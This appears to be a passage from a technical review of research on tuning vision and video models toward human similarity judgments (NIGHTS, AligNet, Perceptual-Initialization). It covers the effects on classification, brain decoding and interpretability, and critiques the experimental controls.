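The losses are in classification. The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has 19 classification datasets, and Sundaram and colleagues trained a linear probe on each. Seven of the datasets form its "natural" group. These are the accuracies in percent before and after tuning:

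| Dataset | DINOv2 | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SynCLR | Average change, all six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 95.5 → 96.2 | 95.4 → 95.7 | 97.3 → 96.0 | 95.5 → 95.0 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 88.9 → 87.7 | 76.5 → 76.4 | 82.4 → 75.8 | 74.3 → 69.7 | −2.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 82.8 → 80.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 | 81.6 → 77.3 | 80.5 → 77.8 | −3.2 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 99.7 → 97.9 | 95.5 → 93.4 | 97.0 → 93.5 | 98.8 → 95.9 | −2.7 |
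| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 95.9 → 89.7 | 87.6 → 85.5 | 90.4 → 83.7 | 92.9 → 90.5 | −3.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 81.9 → 77.0 | 80.6 → 78.1 | 82.3 → 76.6 | 81.4 → 75.7 | −4.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.2 → 63.3 | 65.4 → 69.2 | 73.1 → 70.9 | 56.2 → 70.9 | +3.8 |

Accuracy fell in 35 of the 42 comparisons. Five of the seven gains were on house numbers and the other two on Caltech101. Every model got worse on the remaining five datasets. Some of the drops are large relative to the original models' low error rates. For example, DINOv2 misclassified 4.1% of the pets before tuning and 10.3% afterwards.

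Results were mixed on the "structured" datasets, which test layout rather than category. All six models got better at locating a simple shape, by 18 points on average, and at identifying its rotation, by 8 points. Five of the six got worse at judging distance in driving scenes. Changes on satellite and medical images were mostly small.

Tuning probably made categories harder to separate linearly, whatever the strength of the penalty on a probe's weights. The penalty itself can make a linear transform harmful, but it is a less likely explanation here. Sundaram and colleagues chose its strength separately for each probe from a range spanning a factor of a million, so it could be weak enough to allow large weights where they were useful.

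On Clevr-Count, whether tuning appears to help depends on the readout. Tuning reduced counting error for all six models when counts were predicted from nearest neighbors. When a linear probe classified similar images by the exact number of objects, tuning lowered accuracy for five of the six, with SynCLR dropping from 90.9% to 81.7%. Sundaram and colleagues object that classification is a poor test of counting because it treats 9 and 3 as equally wrong when the answer is 10. That may explain the difference, but the two tests also use the vectors differently, and tuning acts directly on distances, which nearest-neighbor methods use. On the game scenes, tuned backbones likewise picked better examples for OpenFlamingo, but linear probes on the same dataset got worse for five of the six models.

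A later test found a larger loss on ImageNet. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version tuned on NIGHTS and with the newer DINOv3. They scored each model's features by how well 119 people could predict where a feature would appear in a new image:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people on NIGHTS | Interpretability score |
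|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, tuned on NIGHTS | 77% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

Tuning raised agreement with people by almost nine points but lowered accuracy by seven. Without tuning, DINOv3 gained one point of agreement and lost essentially no accuracy, so better pretraining has so far preserved accuracy but improved agreement much less. Colin and colleagues did not tune DINOv3, so it is unclear whether tuning a newer backbone would reduce accuracy as much.

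The tuned model's features were significantly easier to understand than those of either other model. They were also more localized, each responding to a small, consistent part of an image and using less of the surrounding context. Colin and colleagues suggest that this localization explains the drop in accuracy. That would fit the VTAB results, where accuracy fell most on scenes, which depend on the whole picture. However, they compared only one tuned model with its original, so the explanation remains a guess.

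For CLIP there is a further risk, since tuning the image encoder alone can break its match with the text encoder.

### Why the same judgments help and hurt

Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS helps because its images vary in attributes that many vision tasks depend on, including pose, color and the number of objects. Emphasizing these attributes would hurt when images that look alike belong to different classes. For example, tuning that gives more weight to pose and layout would move a spaniel lying on a lawn closer to a terrier lying on the same lawn and further from a spaniel running on a beach.

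The hinge loss does not prevent the backbone's other distinctions from drifting. Each NIGHTS triplet comes from a prompt that names one category, so no triplet tests whether breed should matter more than pose. The gLocal transform includes a term that preserves each image's neighbors, but the hinge loss has no equivalent. Only the small size of the LoRA matrices and the choice of when to stop training limit the drift.

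Most of the VTAB results fit this account. The position and rotation of shapes became easier to decode. Performance barely changed on Caltech101, whose objects differ widely, but fell on pet breeds and flower species. The account explains the drop on textures less well, since a shared pose would not make anyone confuse "striped" with "dotted".

To test whether any extra training on triplets would have had the same effects, Sundaram and colleagues tuned DINO with the same settings on three other sets of 13,900 triplets. One set came from BAPPS and one from THINGS. They built the third from ImageNet without human similarity judgments, making each triplet from two images of one class and one image of another.

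Tuning on NIGHTS gave the best results for counting, garment retrieval, segmentation and depth. Tuning on THINGS made counting and retrieval worse than with the original DINO, while BAPPS and ImageNet changed them little. These other three datasets often made segmentation and depth worse. The gains therefore depend on the content of NIGHTS, not just on extra training. On a sample of VTAB datasets, the original DINO outperformed every tuned version except on a test of object pose, where the NIGHTS-tuned version did best. Tuning on BAPPS or ImageNet often preserved classification performance better than tuning on NIGHTS.

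This comparison is strong evidence for NIGHTS but weaker evidence against THINGS. NIGHTS contains only unanimous judgments, whereas about a third of individual THINGS choices differ from the most popular answer. A hinge loss treats every judgment as certain, so conflicting THINGS choices pull the same images in opposite directions. The THINGS sample also included only 0.3% of the available choices and reused the same 1,854 photographs, while NIGHTS has new images in every triplet. THINGS might have done better with more data and a loss that allows for disagreement.

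The earlier gLocal transform also used THINGS choices but slightly improved few-shot classification, so Sundaram and colleagues call their own classification losses surprising. They propose that judgments about broad categories suit classification better than judgments about appearance do. How the judgments enter the network probably matters too. *HumanGuideNet* (2026) leaves CLIP's original vectors intact and combines them with separate features trained on THINGS. With five examples per class, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 55.8% to 70.1%, compared with 57.8% for gLocal. Some of that increase may come from having more features, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.8% to 59.2% with a single example per class. Even so, training on THINGS judgments clearly does not always harm classification. The 2025 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that direct fine-tuning on THINGS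 can hurt other tasks, and it avoids the problem by training on a much larger set of judgments generated by a model.

The losses might also come from tuning on generated images, since Stable Diffusion made all the NIGHTS pictures and the backbones were tested on real photographs. SynCLR is a useful control because its pretraining already used generated images. After tuning on NIGHTS, it still got worse on six of the seven natural datasets, including a drop from 81.4% to 75.7% on scenes. Sundaram and colleagues therefore attribute the losses to the perceptual alignment. Their control makes the generated images a less likely cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the human choices. To do that, they would have had to tune on the same NIGHTS images with shuffled or machine-made answers.

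The amount of tuning also matters. When Sundaram and colleagues varied the number of training steps, garment retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed better than the original model's. With batches of 16, one pass through the 13,900 triplets takes 869 steps, so retrieval peaked after little more than one pass. In the main experiments, they trained for up to eight passes and chose the stopping point by agreement with NIGHTS. A shorter run might have kept more of the gains and avoided some of the losses, but they varied the number of steps only for retrieval, not for classification.

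### Decoding images from brain activity

Tuned encoders also make it easier to tell from brain signals which picture a person is looking at. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people had watched rapid series of photographs, each shown for a tenth of a second.

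The researchers trained a network to turn each EEG recording into a vector close to the image encoder's vector for the same photograph. The image encoder stayed frozen. At test time, the system had to find the right photograph among 200 new ones, so guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. Replacing the original encoders with the versions tuned by Sundaram and colleagues gave these results with one EEG network:

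| Image encoder | Original | Tuned on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 20.6% | 41.9% |
| CLIP | 28.6% | 42.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.2% | 49.6% |
| DINO | 46.0% | 54.2% |
| SynCLR | 44.2% | 58.4% |

The tuned encoders also did better than the originals with three other EEG networks. Encoders aligned in other ways, including with gLocal, usually performed about as well as the originals and sometimes better. Rajabi and colleagues think a brief glimpse mostly conveys shape, orientation and color, which NIGHTS judgments emphasize, while the similarities behind gLocal take longer to see.

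Most of the advantage disappeared when the system had to decode recordings from a person who was not in the training data. Tuning improved CLIP from 7.9% to 11.4%, but DINO and the ensemble changed by at most 0.1 points. This suggests that tuning makes the image vectors easier to predict from one person's signals but does not overcome the differences between brains. The test also suits tuned encoders, because it ranks images by distance and all 200 photographs show different concepts. It would not reveal the kind of damage that appeared on pet breeds.

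### Video models and social similarity

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026) reports almost no capability cost from tuning video models on how people compare social situations. Garcia and Isik collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments from 245 participants on 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. They trained the models on 200 clips and tested them on the other 50.

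Their loss combines a hinge loss on triplets, as in DreamSim, with an RSA term. The hinge loss has a margin of 0.2 and corrects individual comparisons. Six times per epoch, the RSA term takes a set of 24 clips and rewards a higher correlation between the model's distances and the human ones, which shapes the overall arrangement of the model's representations. LoRA kept the trained weights below 2% of the total, and tuning one mid-sized model took about 2.5 hours on a single A100.

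Garcia and Isik measured agreement with people as a squared rank correlation, with an estimated ceiling of 0.213. Fine-tuning on human similarity judgments raised the score of V-JEPA 2.1, a self-supervised video model from Meta, from 0.058 to 0.165. The larger V-JEPA 2 reached 0.172, or 81% of the ceiling. Before tuning, every vision model they tested scored below a language model given only captions of the clips, which scored 0.134. Tuning V-JEPA 2.1 to match the caption similarities instead gave just 0.123, so the human judgments supplied information that the captions did not.

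The correlation part of the loss added little. V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.158 with triplets alone, and the difference from its score with the full loss is far smaller than the uncertainty from the small test set. For CLIP and VideoMAE, the two measures of alignment moved in opposite directions after tuning. The correlation rose, but the share of correct odd-one-out choices fell by about two points. Those drops could be noise, since there were only 368 test triplets. Even so, the claim of consistent gains across models depends on the correlation, which is close to what the training optimized.

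To check whether tuning harmed action recognition, Garcia and Isik trained linear probes on UCF101, a set of videos showing 101 kinds of human action. V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.3%. The accuracy of TimeSformer, which had been trained on action labels, went from 95.75% to 95.70%, well within the variation between runs. In another test, a probe classified two moving geometric shapes as friendly, neutral or hostile to each other. Tuning raised V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy from 55% to 81%, close to the level of agreement among people.

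These results show that tuning on human judgments does not always reduce accuracy. The judgments may also suit the tasks better here than in the image studies, since participants were told to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. But UCF101 is an easy test because many of its actions, such as archery and typing, look nothing alike. NIGHTS tuning also did little harm on Caltech101, whose objects are similarly distinct. Garcia and Isik tested only two of their five tuned models on UCF101. A test on closely related actions, such as different strokes in one sport, would be more comparable to the pet breeds and flower species on which the image models lost accuracy.

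## Distilling human-like structure into whole models

Fine-tuning a backbone directly on THINGS tends to make it worse at other tasks, and collecting human judgments about a million more photographs would be very expensive. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted a large network to the THINGS choices and used it in place of people to label ten million new triplets of ordinary photographs. They then fine-tuned other networks on these labels, which they call the *AligNet* dataset. The tuned networks' choices matched people's much more often, and the networks usually classified images better too, though a control without any human data produced a large part of the improvement in classification.

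### A teacher that reproduces human disagreement

The stand-in, or *teacher*, is SigLIP-So400m, an image-text network with about 400 million parameters that encodes each image as 1,152 numbers. The researchers froze it and fitted a linear transform to THINGS, using the same penalty as the global transform.

The researchers changed the target because a single recorded choice doesn't show whether most people would have agreed with it. They used VICE, which represents each THINGS object as a vector and estimates the uncertainty of each coordinate. They drew 50 random versions of the vectors and averaged the resulting softmax probabilities to estimate how people's answers would divide among the three possible pairs.

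The transform then minimizes the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the estimated human probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the three pairs

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose 70% of people would pair the cat with the lizard, 20% the lizard with the fern, and 10% the cat with the fern. The example network's probabilities of 36%, 44% and 20% give a divergence of 0.24. A network that assigns 98% to the most popular pair and 1% to each of the others picks the right odd one out, but its divergence is higher, at 0.59. If the target were instead one person's choice of cat and lizard, the overconfident network would have a loss of only 0.02, compared with 1.02 for the example network.

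The transform raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, it performs as well as gLocal on downstream tasks and doesn't need an extra set of images to preserve which images are each image's neighbors.

### Ten million new judgments

The researchers ran the transformed teacher on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs and sorted its output vectors into 500 clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that groups points around shared centers. Each AligNet triplet has two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher labels it with three probabilities instead of a single answer.

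Networks tuned on randomly drawn triplets were consistently and substantially worse at learning new classes from one example than networks tuned on triplets chosen using clusters. Three random ImageNet photographs almost always show three different classes, so such triplets probably provide little information about which things belong close together. Using ImageNet labels in place of the clusters worked about equally well, so the method doesn't need labels, but avoiding them doesn't improve the results.

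The amount of data mattered less. Most of the benefit remained with a hundredth of the photographs (about 13,000) or a hundredth of the triplets (about 100,000). THINGS has far more than 100,000 choices, which makes it harder to explain why it works so badly as direct training data. When the researchers fine-tuned DINO and SigLIP directly on THINGS with many settings, ImageNet accuracy from one example per class fell below the original network's in almost all cases. Even agreement with THINGS ended up lower than after tuning on AligNet, which indicates overfitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the random triplets and the all-or-nothing choices may be the cause.

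### What the students learn, and what they keep

The networks that learn from the teacher are its *students*. If a student starts with pretrained weights θ* and tuning changes them to θ, the objective for a batch of B triplets is

minimize (1/B) Σₛ KL(tₛ‖uₛ) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

Here tₛ stands for the teacher's three probabilities for triplet s, and uₛ for the student's. Both come from a softmax over dot products, with a temperature of 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student.

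The KL term transfers the relations among the three images, including how close a decision is. The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's vectors, so a student with 768 dimensions can learn from a teacher with 1,152 and keep its own axes.

The other term penalizes the squared distance between the student's current and pretrained weights, with λ setting the penalty's strength. It protects abilities that the triplets don't test. If spaniels and terriers fall into the same cluster, for example, the triplets give little guidance on how to tell them apart, and the penalty discourages the student from losing that ability. The NIGHTS fine-tuning had no such term. But the protection is indirect, because distance between weights is a poor measure of change in behavior. A small change to one influential weight can alter more nearest-neighbor relationships than large changes elsewhere.

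The main students were seven vision transformers: three ImageNet classifiers of different sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), the self-supervised DINO and DINOv2, SigLIP, and the captioning model CapPa. The last four all used the mid-sized ViT-B architecture.

### Agreement with people after tuning

On the Levels triplets, tuning brought students that had started far apart to similar scores:

| Triplets | Seven students before | Seven students after | Agreement among people |
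|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 40.8% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4% to 93.7% | 93.1% to 94.2% | 89.2% |

For coarse triplets, the paper's main text gives slightly narrower ranges, 36.09% to 57.38% before tuning and 65.70% to 68.56% after. These ranges leave out ViT-L, which had the lowest score before tuning and the highest after.

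The students can exceed the human agreement score because that score reflects individuals, who are noisier than the majority. If four of five people choose the fern as the odd one out and the fifth chooses the cat, agreement among people is 80%, but a model that chooses the fern scores 100%. A model could in principle score well above the 68.6% reached here, but it is unclear how far above, because the majority among five people is partly a matter of chance on a contested triplet. On THINGS, where models have to match individual choices, the students reached 59.4% to 62.5%, below the ceiling of about 67%.

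Tuning improved fine distinctions less. DINO scored 62.92% on fine triplets both before and after tuning. On the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected within single categories, tuning helped for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this is because THINGS has more concepts related to animals and cars. If so, the method mostly adds human-like structure for the kinds of object the human data already cover well.

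Tuning also made the students more likely to be uncertain about the same triplets as people. The researchers measured a student's uncertainty by the *entropy* of its three probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all three are equal. They compared it with how long people took to answer, since people tend to be slower when unsure. The median response time was 2.0 seconds on class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds on coarse ones. On coarse triplets, the correlation between entropy and response time rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning to between 0.48 and 0.51 after. Disagreement among participants had a lower correlation with response time, 0.33, although five answers per triplet give only a rough measure of disagreement.

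### Classification, robustness and low-level similarity

To test what else had changed, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the tuned backbones and trained linear probes on them. The hardest test was *one-shot* classification, in which the probe is trained on a single labeled photograph of each class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, across ten datasets that included birds, flowers, textures and scenes. Muttenthaler and colleagues show the other eight only as points in a chart, without naming them or reporting the size of any losses. This omission matters because NIGHTS tuning hurt performance on a few specific kinds of dataset while helping on others.

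The largest gain mentioned was on pet breeds, where DINOv2's one-shot accuracy increased 2.7-fold, so it must have started at 37% or less. But in the NIGHTS study, a probe trained on many labeled photographs reached 95.9% with the same type of backbone. DINOv2 already encoded what separates the breeds, so tuning probably added little of that information and mainly made it easier to find from one example.

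The gains were smaller when labels were plentiful. Accuracy on ImageNet ReaL, a version of the ImageNet test with corrected labels, rose by 1.5 points on average. By contrast, tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS had lowered its ImageNet accuracy by seven points. The penalty on weight changes may explain some of the difference, but AligNet also has the advantage of being tuned on ImageNet photographs.

Every student improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, including Entity-13, on which gLocal had also helped. In these tests, a probe might learn "dog" from dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles. However, the poodles are new only to the probe. BREEDS reuses ImageNet classes, and AligNet draws its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set, so the backbone had already learned from the teacher where poodles belong.

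A network trained from random weights on AligNet's triplets alone nearly matched the pretrained and tuned students on THINGS and on two of the four BREEDS benchmarks. But its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. The triplet judgments can teach a network broad categories without pretraining, but they can't replace pretraining for finer distinctions.

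Results on unusual images were more mixed:

- **ImageNet-A** contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Tuning raised accuracy by up to 9.5 points. The tuned ViT-B classifier still identified only 15.2% of them correctly.
- **ImageNet-C** contains noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs. The average gain was 1.8 points, but SigLIP got slightly worse.
- **ImageNet-R** contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The average gain was 1.4 points, and SigLIP again declined slightly.

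The researchers also checked whether the new structure had harmed low-level similarity, using BAPPS, a dataset of distorted image patches. Scores for the five backbones they tested changed by less than two points on each type of distortion. Most changes were slight improvements, though DINO got significantly worse on one of the two main subsets. This is weak evidence that the training preserves low-level perception, because the researchers read out the first five layers of each network, while the training acts on the final output. BAPPS also doesn't test the mid-level similarity that NIGHTS measures.

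### How much of the gain needs human judgments

A strong teacher can improve a student even if the teacher is not especially human-like. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP teacher, leaving out the transform fitted to human choices. They also fitted such a transform directly to each frozen student. These are the odd-one-out accuracies on coarse triplets:

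| Student | Original | Distilled without human data | Linear transform only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S classifier | 40.1% | 58.8% | 46.3% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L classifier | 35.5% | 57.8% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| DINO | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

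Distillation without human data gave the three classifiers about two thirds of the full gain and SigLIP less than a quarter, and it made DINOv2 eight points worse. Most of the distilled students also scored higher than the unaligned teacher, which reached 50.2%. The clustering may explain this, because it repeatedly presents two similar photographs alongside a different one, which rewards grouping even when the teacher's similarity scores aren't very human-like.

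The linear transform did almost as well as AligNet for SigLIP and slightly better for CapPa. Those backbones, which were trained with text, already encoded the broad categories in a form that a linear transform could extract. The classifiers apparently did not, and changing their weights added 21 to 27 points beyond what a transform achieved. So whether full retraining is worthwhile for human alignment depends heavily on the backbone.

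For one-shot classification, human judgments made a much smaller difference. AligNet beat distillation without human data in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, which was statistically significant. But its lead over that baseline was much smaller than its lead over the original networks, so a large part of the improvement came from the teacher and the distillation method. Making the teacher more human-like slightly raised its students' one-shot accuracy on average, so it had no average capability cost on this measure.

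The paper reports no such control for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, where the gains could also come mostly from the stronger teacher. For BREEDS, there is some indirect evidence against this, because the teacher itself improved on all four benchmarks after training on the judgments it had generated. It had no larger model to learn from, so the human-fitted transform, or the clustering done with it, must have contributed something.

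Another experiment used human ratings to compare the two kinds of tuning. The researchers selected 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair from a single category, whose similarity differed most between the two versions of ViT-B. They had 49 people rate how similar the paired photographs were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 with those of the version tuned without human data. That version seemed to separate photographs by superficial traits such as color and style. For example, it placed two golf carts far apart, while AligNet kept them close. However, the instructions told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which favored AligNet, and the pairs were extreme cases, so the correlations don't carry over to ordinary photographs.

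### Which models benefit most

Larger ImageNet classifiers benefited more from AligNet. Average accuracy with ten examples per class rose by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. Before tuning, the smallest classifier did best on BREEDS and the largest did worst, but tuning reversed the order. The researchers suggest that larger models can absorb the added global structure more easily. Size alone did not produce human alignment in these models, but it may have helped once they were trained for it.

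Stronger pretraining, by contrast, reduced the benefit. SigLIP2, a newer and better version of SigLIP, gained less than its predecessor in few-shot classification and on BREEDS, and its results on the tests with unusual images barely changed or got worse. The larger classifiers had more room to improve because they started out worse, so their gains don't imply that the benefit will keep growing in the best available backbones.

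### Brain activity and interpretability

In 2026, Mahner and colleagues tested nine models that other researchers had tuned toward human similarity judgments, citing the AligNet work. In eight of the nine, tuning increased *universality*, their measure of how often a model's dimensions recur in other models. The tuned models also better predicted human odd-one-out choices, as expected after such training. They were better at predicting neural activity in the monkey inferior temporal cortex too, which is more informative because the training used no brain data.

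Students trained from the same teacher would become more alike regardless of what it had learned. This matters less if the comparison set is the same varied collection of 162 models used in the main analysis. But only a comparison with students of an unaligned teacher could show whether the human judgments caused the change.

Greater universality might also make a model easier to understand. Mahner and colleagues showed online participants the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions and asked what the photographs had in common. Participants found no clear theme for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly reflected object concepts, alone or mixed with visual appearance.

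This fits the link between THINGS alignment and understandable features that Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found in six vision transformers. Both findings are correlations, and the labeled dimensions came from the 162 models rather than the tuned ones. Tuning DINOv2 on NIGHTS also made its features easier to understand, so alignment on broad categories isn't the only possible route.

### The range of models and uses tested

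Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) described the work as a step toward more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, all of them vision transformers. The three classifiers have 22 million, 87 million and 305 million parameters, and most other students are about the size of the middle one. The teacher, the largest model tuned, has about 400 million. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have similar gaps in their global structure, because predicting the next word mainly requires separating likely words from one another, but they did not test this.

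The classification results also depend on linear probes trained on frozen backbones. They don't show how well a tuned image encoder still works with the text encoder it was trained with, which matters for classifying images from written labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that AligNet should improve Tip-Adapter, a method that combines such text-based classification with a few labeled images, but they base this on earlier results with gLocal, which doesn't change the encoder's weights, rather than on a test of AligNet models. Results from frozen backbones also don't show what happens to the new structure, or to the accuracy gains, when a developer then trains all of the weights for another task.

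## Adding human judgments before, during or after pretraining

Linear transforms, NIGHTS fine-tuning and AligNet all add human structure to a network after pretraining. Most recent work still follows this order. Garcia and Isik tuned pretrained video models, and the nine AligNet models that Mahner and colleagues tested also started as ordinary backbones. On average, these nine matched 48.0% of human odd-one-out choices before tuning and 57.9% after it. Developers could instead train on human judgments first, or mix them into pretraining.

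### What each placement assumes

The choice of when to add human judgments depends partly on *path dependence*, which is how much a trained network depends on its starting point and the course of its training. *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that an early intervention can strongly shape the finished model if path dependence is high, but that if it is low, the data and the objective lead to much the same result from any starting point. The post also describes an intermediate case, where the effect of a small early intervention fades but a large one moves the network to a different solution that further training preserves.

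Training on human judgments before pretraining assumes high path dependence, because some effect of the short first stage has to last through the much longer pretraining. Tuning on them after pretraining also relies on path dependence, because the model has to keep abilities it learned in pretraining that the human judgments don't test.

Training on human judgments and the pretraining objective at the same time requires neither assumption. The human-judgment term stays in the loss until training ends, so its effect doesn't have to persist through a stage without it. But the developer has to choose the term's weight and needs enough human data for a long training run.

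A network's starting point matters more under some training methods than others. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap. The gap was only 4 to 5 points with the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon, and it disappeared with a well-tuned version of gradient descent. The starting point had more influence when batches were larger.

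AdamW is a common choice for training image-text models, so the scale of their starting weights may have little lasting effect. Structure learned from data could last longer than scale, which is only a single number.

### Training on NIGHTS first

In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested adding human judgments before pretraining, with a method called Perceptual-Initialization. They took a CLIP model with random weights and trained only its image encoder, a ViT-B/32, on the NIGHTS triplets for 32 epochs. They used the same hinge loss that others had used to fine-tune pretrained backbones on NIGHTS. This stage took half an hour on six A100 GPUs, or about 3 GPU-hours.

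They then trained the image encoder together with a new text encoder on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images, using CLIP's usual contrastive loss. This second stage took about 3,800 GPU-hours, so training on the human judgments used less than 0.1% of the compute. The control model went through the same second stage, but both of its encoders started from random weights.

Hu and colleagues tested *zero-shot* classification, in which the model compares an image's vector with the vectors of written class names and picks the closest, without any labeled examples. They also tested retrieval, in which the model must find a caption that belongs to a given image, or the reverse. These are some of the results, including the caption retrieval scores from *Beginning with You*:

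| Test | Random start | NIGHTS first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| STL-10 (ten common kinds of object) | 58.6% | 73.2% |
| Flower species | 18.7% | 26.7% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 11.6% | 17.2% |
| Textures | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| House numbers | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Caltech-101 (varied objects) | 47.9% | 44.7% |
| Flickr30k, first caption correct | 14.2% | 21.3% |
| COCO, first caption correct | 7.3% | 10.0% |

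The NIGHTS-first model did better on 23 of the 29 classification sets, tied on one and did worse on five. On four of the six sets where it did not do better, both models were about as accurate as random guessing, so the count probably understates its advantage.

These results reverse the pattern seen when researchers tuned finished backbones on NIGHTS, where accuracy fell on flowers, breeds and textures and usually rose on house numbers. The comparison is inexact because the earlier tests used linear probes and these are zero-shot, but it makes it less likely that the finished model does better simply because it gives more weight to pose and layout. Hu and colleagues say the gains were largest on datasets whose objects overlap with those in NIGHTS.

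The paper gives two accounts of when the advantage appeared. Its abstract places the ImageNet gain at about the 15th of the 32 epochs, while the results section describes a sizable head start. This matters because a temporary head start should shrink as the control catches up, whereas a late gain would suggest that the first stage led training to a different solution.

### How strong the evidence is

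Both models perform poorly for the data they were trained on. *RWKV-CLIP* (2024) reports 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet for an ordinary CLIP with the same type of image encoder, also trained on YFCC15M. This is more than twice the control's accuracy. That CLIP also ranks a correct COCO caption first for 20.8% of images, against the control's 7.3%. The control is slightly better at finding the image that matches a caption, at 14.7% against 13.0%, and the two are nearly equal on CIFAR-10. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the researchers ran the tests rather than from how well the models learned.

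Another possible reason is the batch size. Hu and colleagues trained on 30,720 image-text pairs at a time, so 32 epochs gave only about 15,600 weight updates. The RWKV-CLIP model also trained for 32 epochs, but its batches of 4,096 gave about 117,000 updates. A network that gets few updates could benefit from almost anything that speeds up early learning, and the benefit might disappear with more updates. Hu and colleagues expect the opposite, since their model's advantage grew as it saw more pairs. But that trend comes from a run that ended at 18.9% on ImageNet and may not continue among better models.

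Hu and colleagues' 3.8-point ImageNet gain could also be due to chance. They motivate their method by noting that an unusual random seed can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, yet they report no repeated runs. Improvement on 23 datasets doesn't rule out luck, because all 23 comparisons involve the same two trained networks, and one lucky seed could raise many scores at once.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a control model trained on the NIGHTS images without the human choices. The control skipped the first stage, so the gain could come from seeing 60,000 extra images, or from any preliminary training that gives the weights a useful structure.

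Preliminary training can help even without human judgments. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a vision transformer to fill in missing symbols in sequences of balanced brackets, with no images. This warm-up used 1% of the training budget and raised later ImageNet accuracy from 77.49% to 79.21%. Setting the attention weights by a formula that imitates trained networks, without warm-up training, gave 78.68%. *Procedural Core* (2026) reports a gain of 2.2 points from a newer method that first trains a small recurrent model on the same kind of symbolic data and then uses it to initialize the transformer.

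These were supervised classifiers, so their gains aren't directly comparable with CLIP's 3.8 points. Warm-ups also don't always help. Shinnick and colleagues also tried computer-generated fractal images, which raised accuracy by 0.57 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 3.91 points on CIFAR-100. A model initialized on NIGHTS images with shuffled answers might therefore match the one trained on the real answers or fall well short of it.

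A control trained on shuffled human data is feasible. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) included one when it tuned a vision transformer toward human patterns of attention. Shuffling keeps the images and the amount of training the same but breaks the link between each image and the human response to it. For Perceptual-Initialization, the control would require only 3 more GPU-hours of preliminary training, but also another full run of the second stage.

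### Tuning the same model afterwards

Hu and colleagues also tuned their finished control model on NIGHTS for eight epochs. Its choices then matched human judgments on 91% of held-out NIGHTS triplets, but its zero-shot accuracy and retrieval collapsed. According to the paper's text, the share of COCO images for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. The paper's table lists the starting value as 7.3% for COCO and 14.2% for Flickr30k, so the text seems to mix up the two datasets, though the drop is severe from either value.

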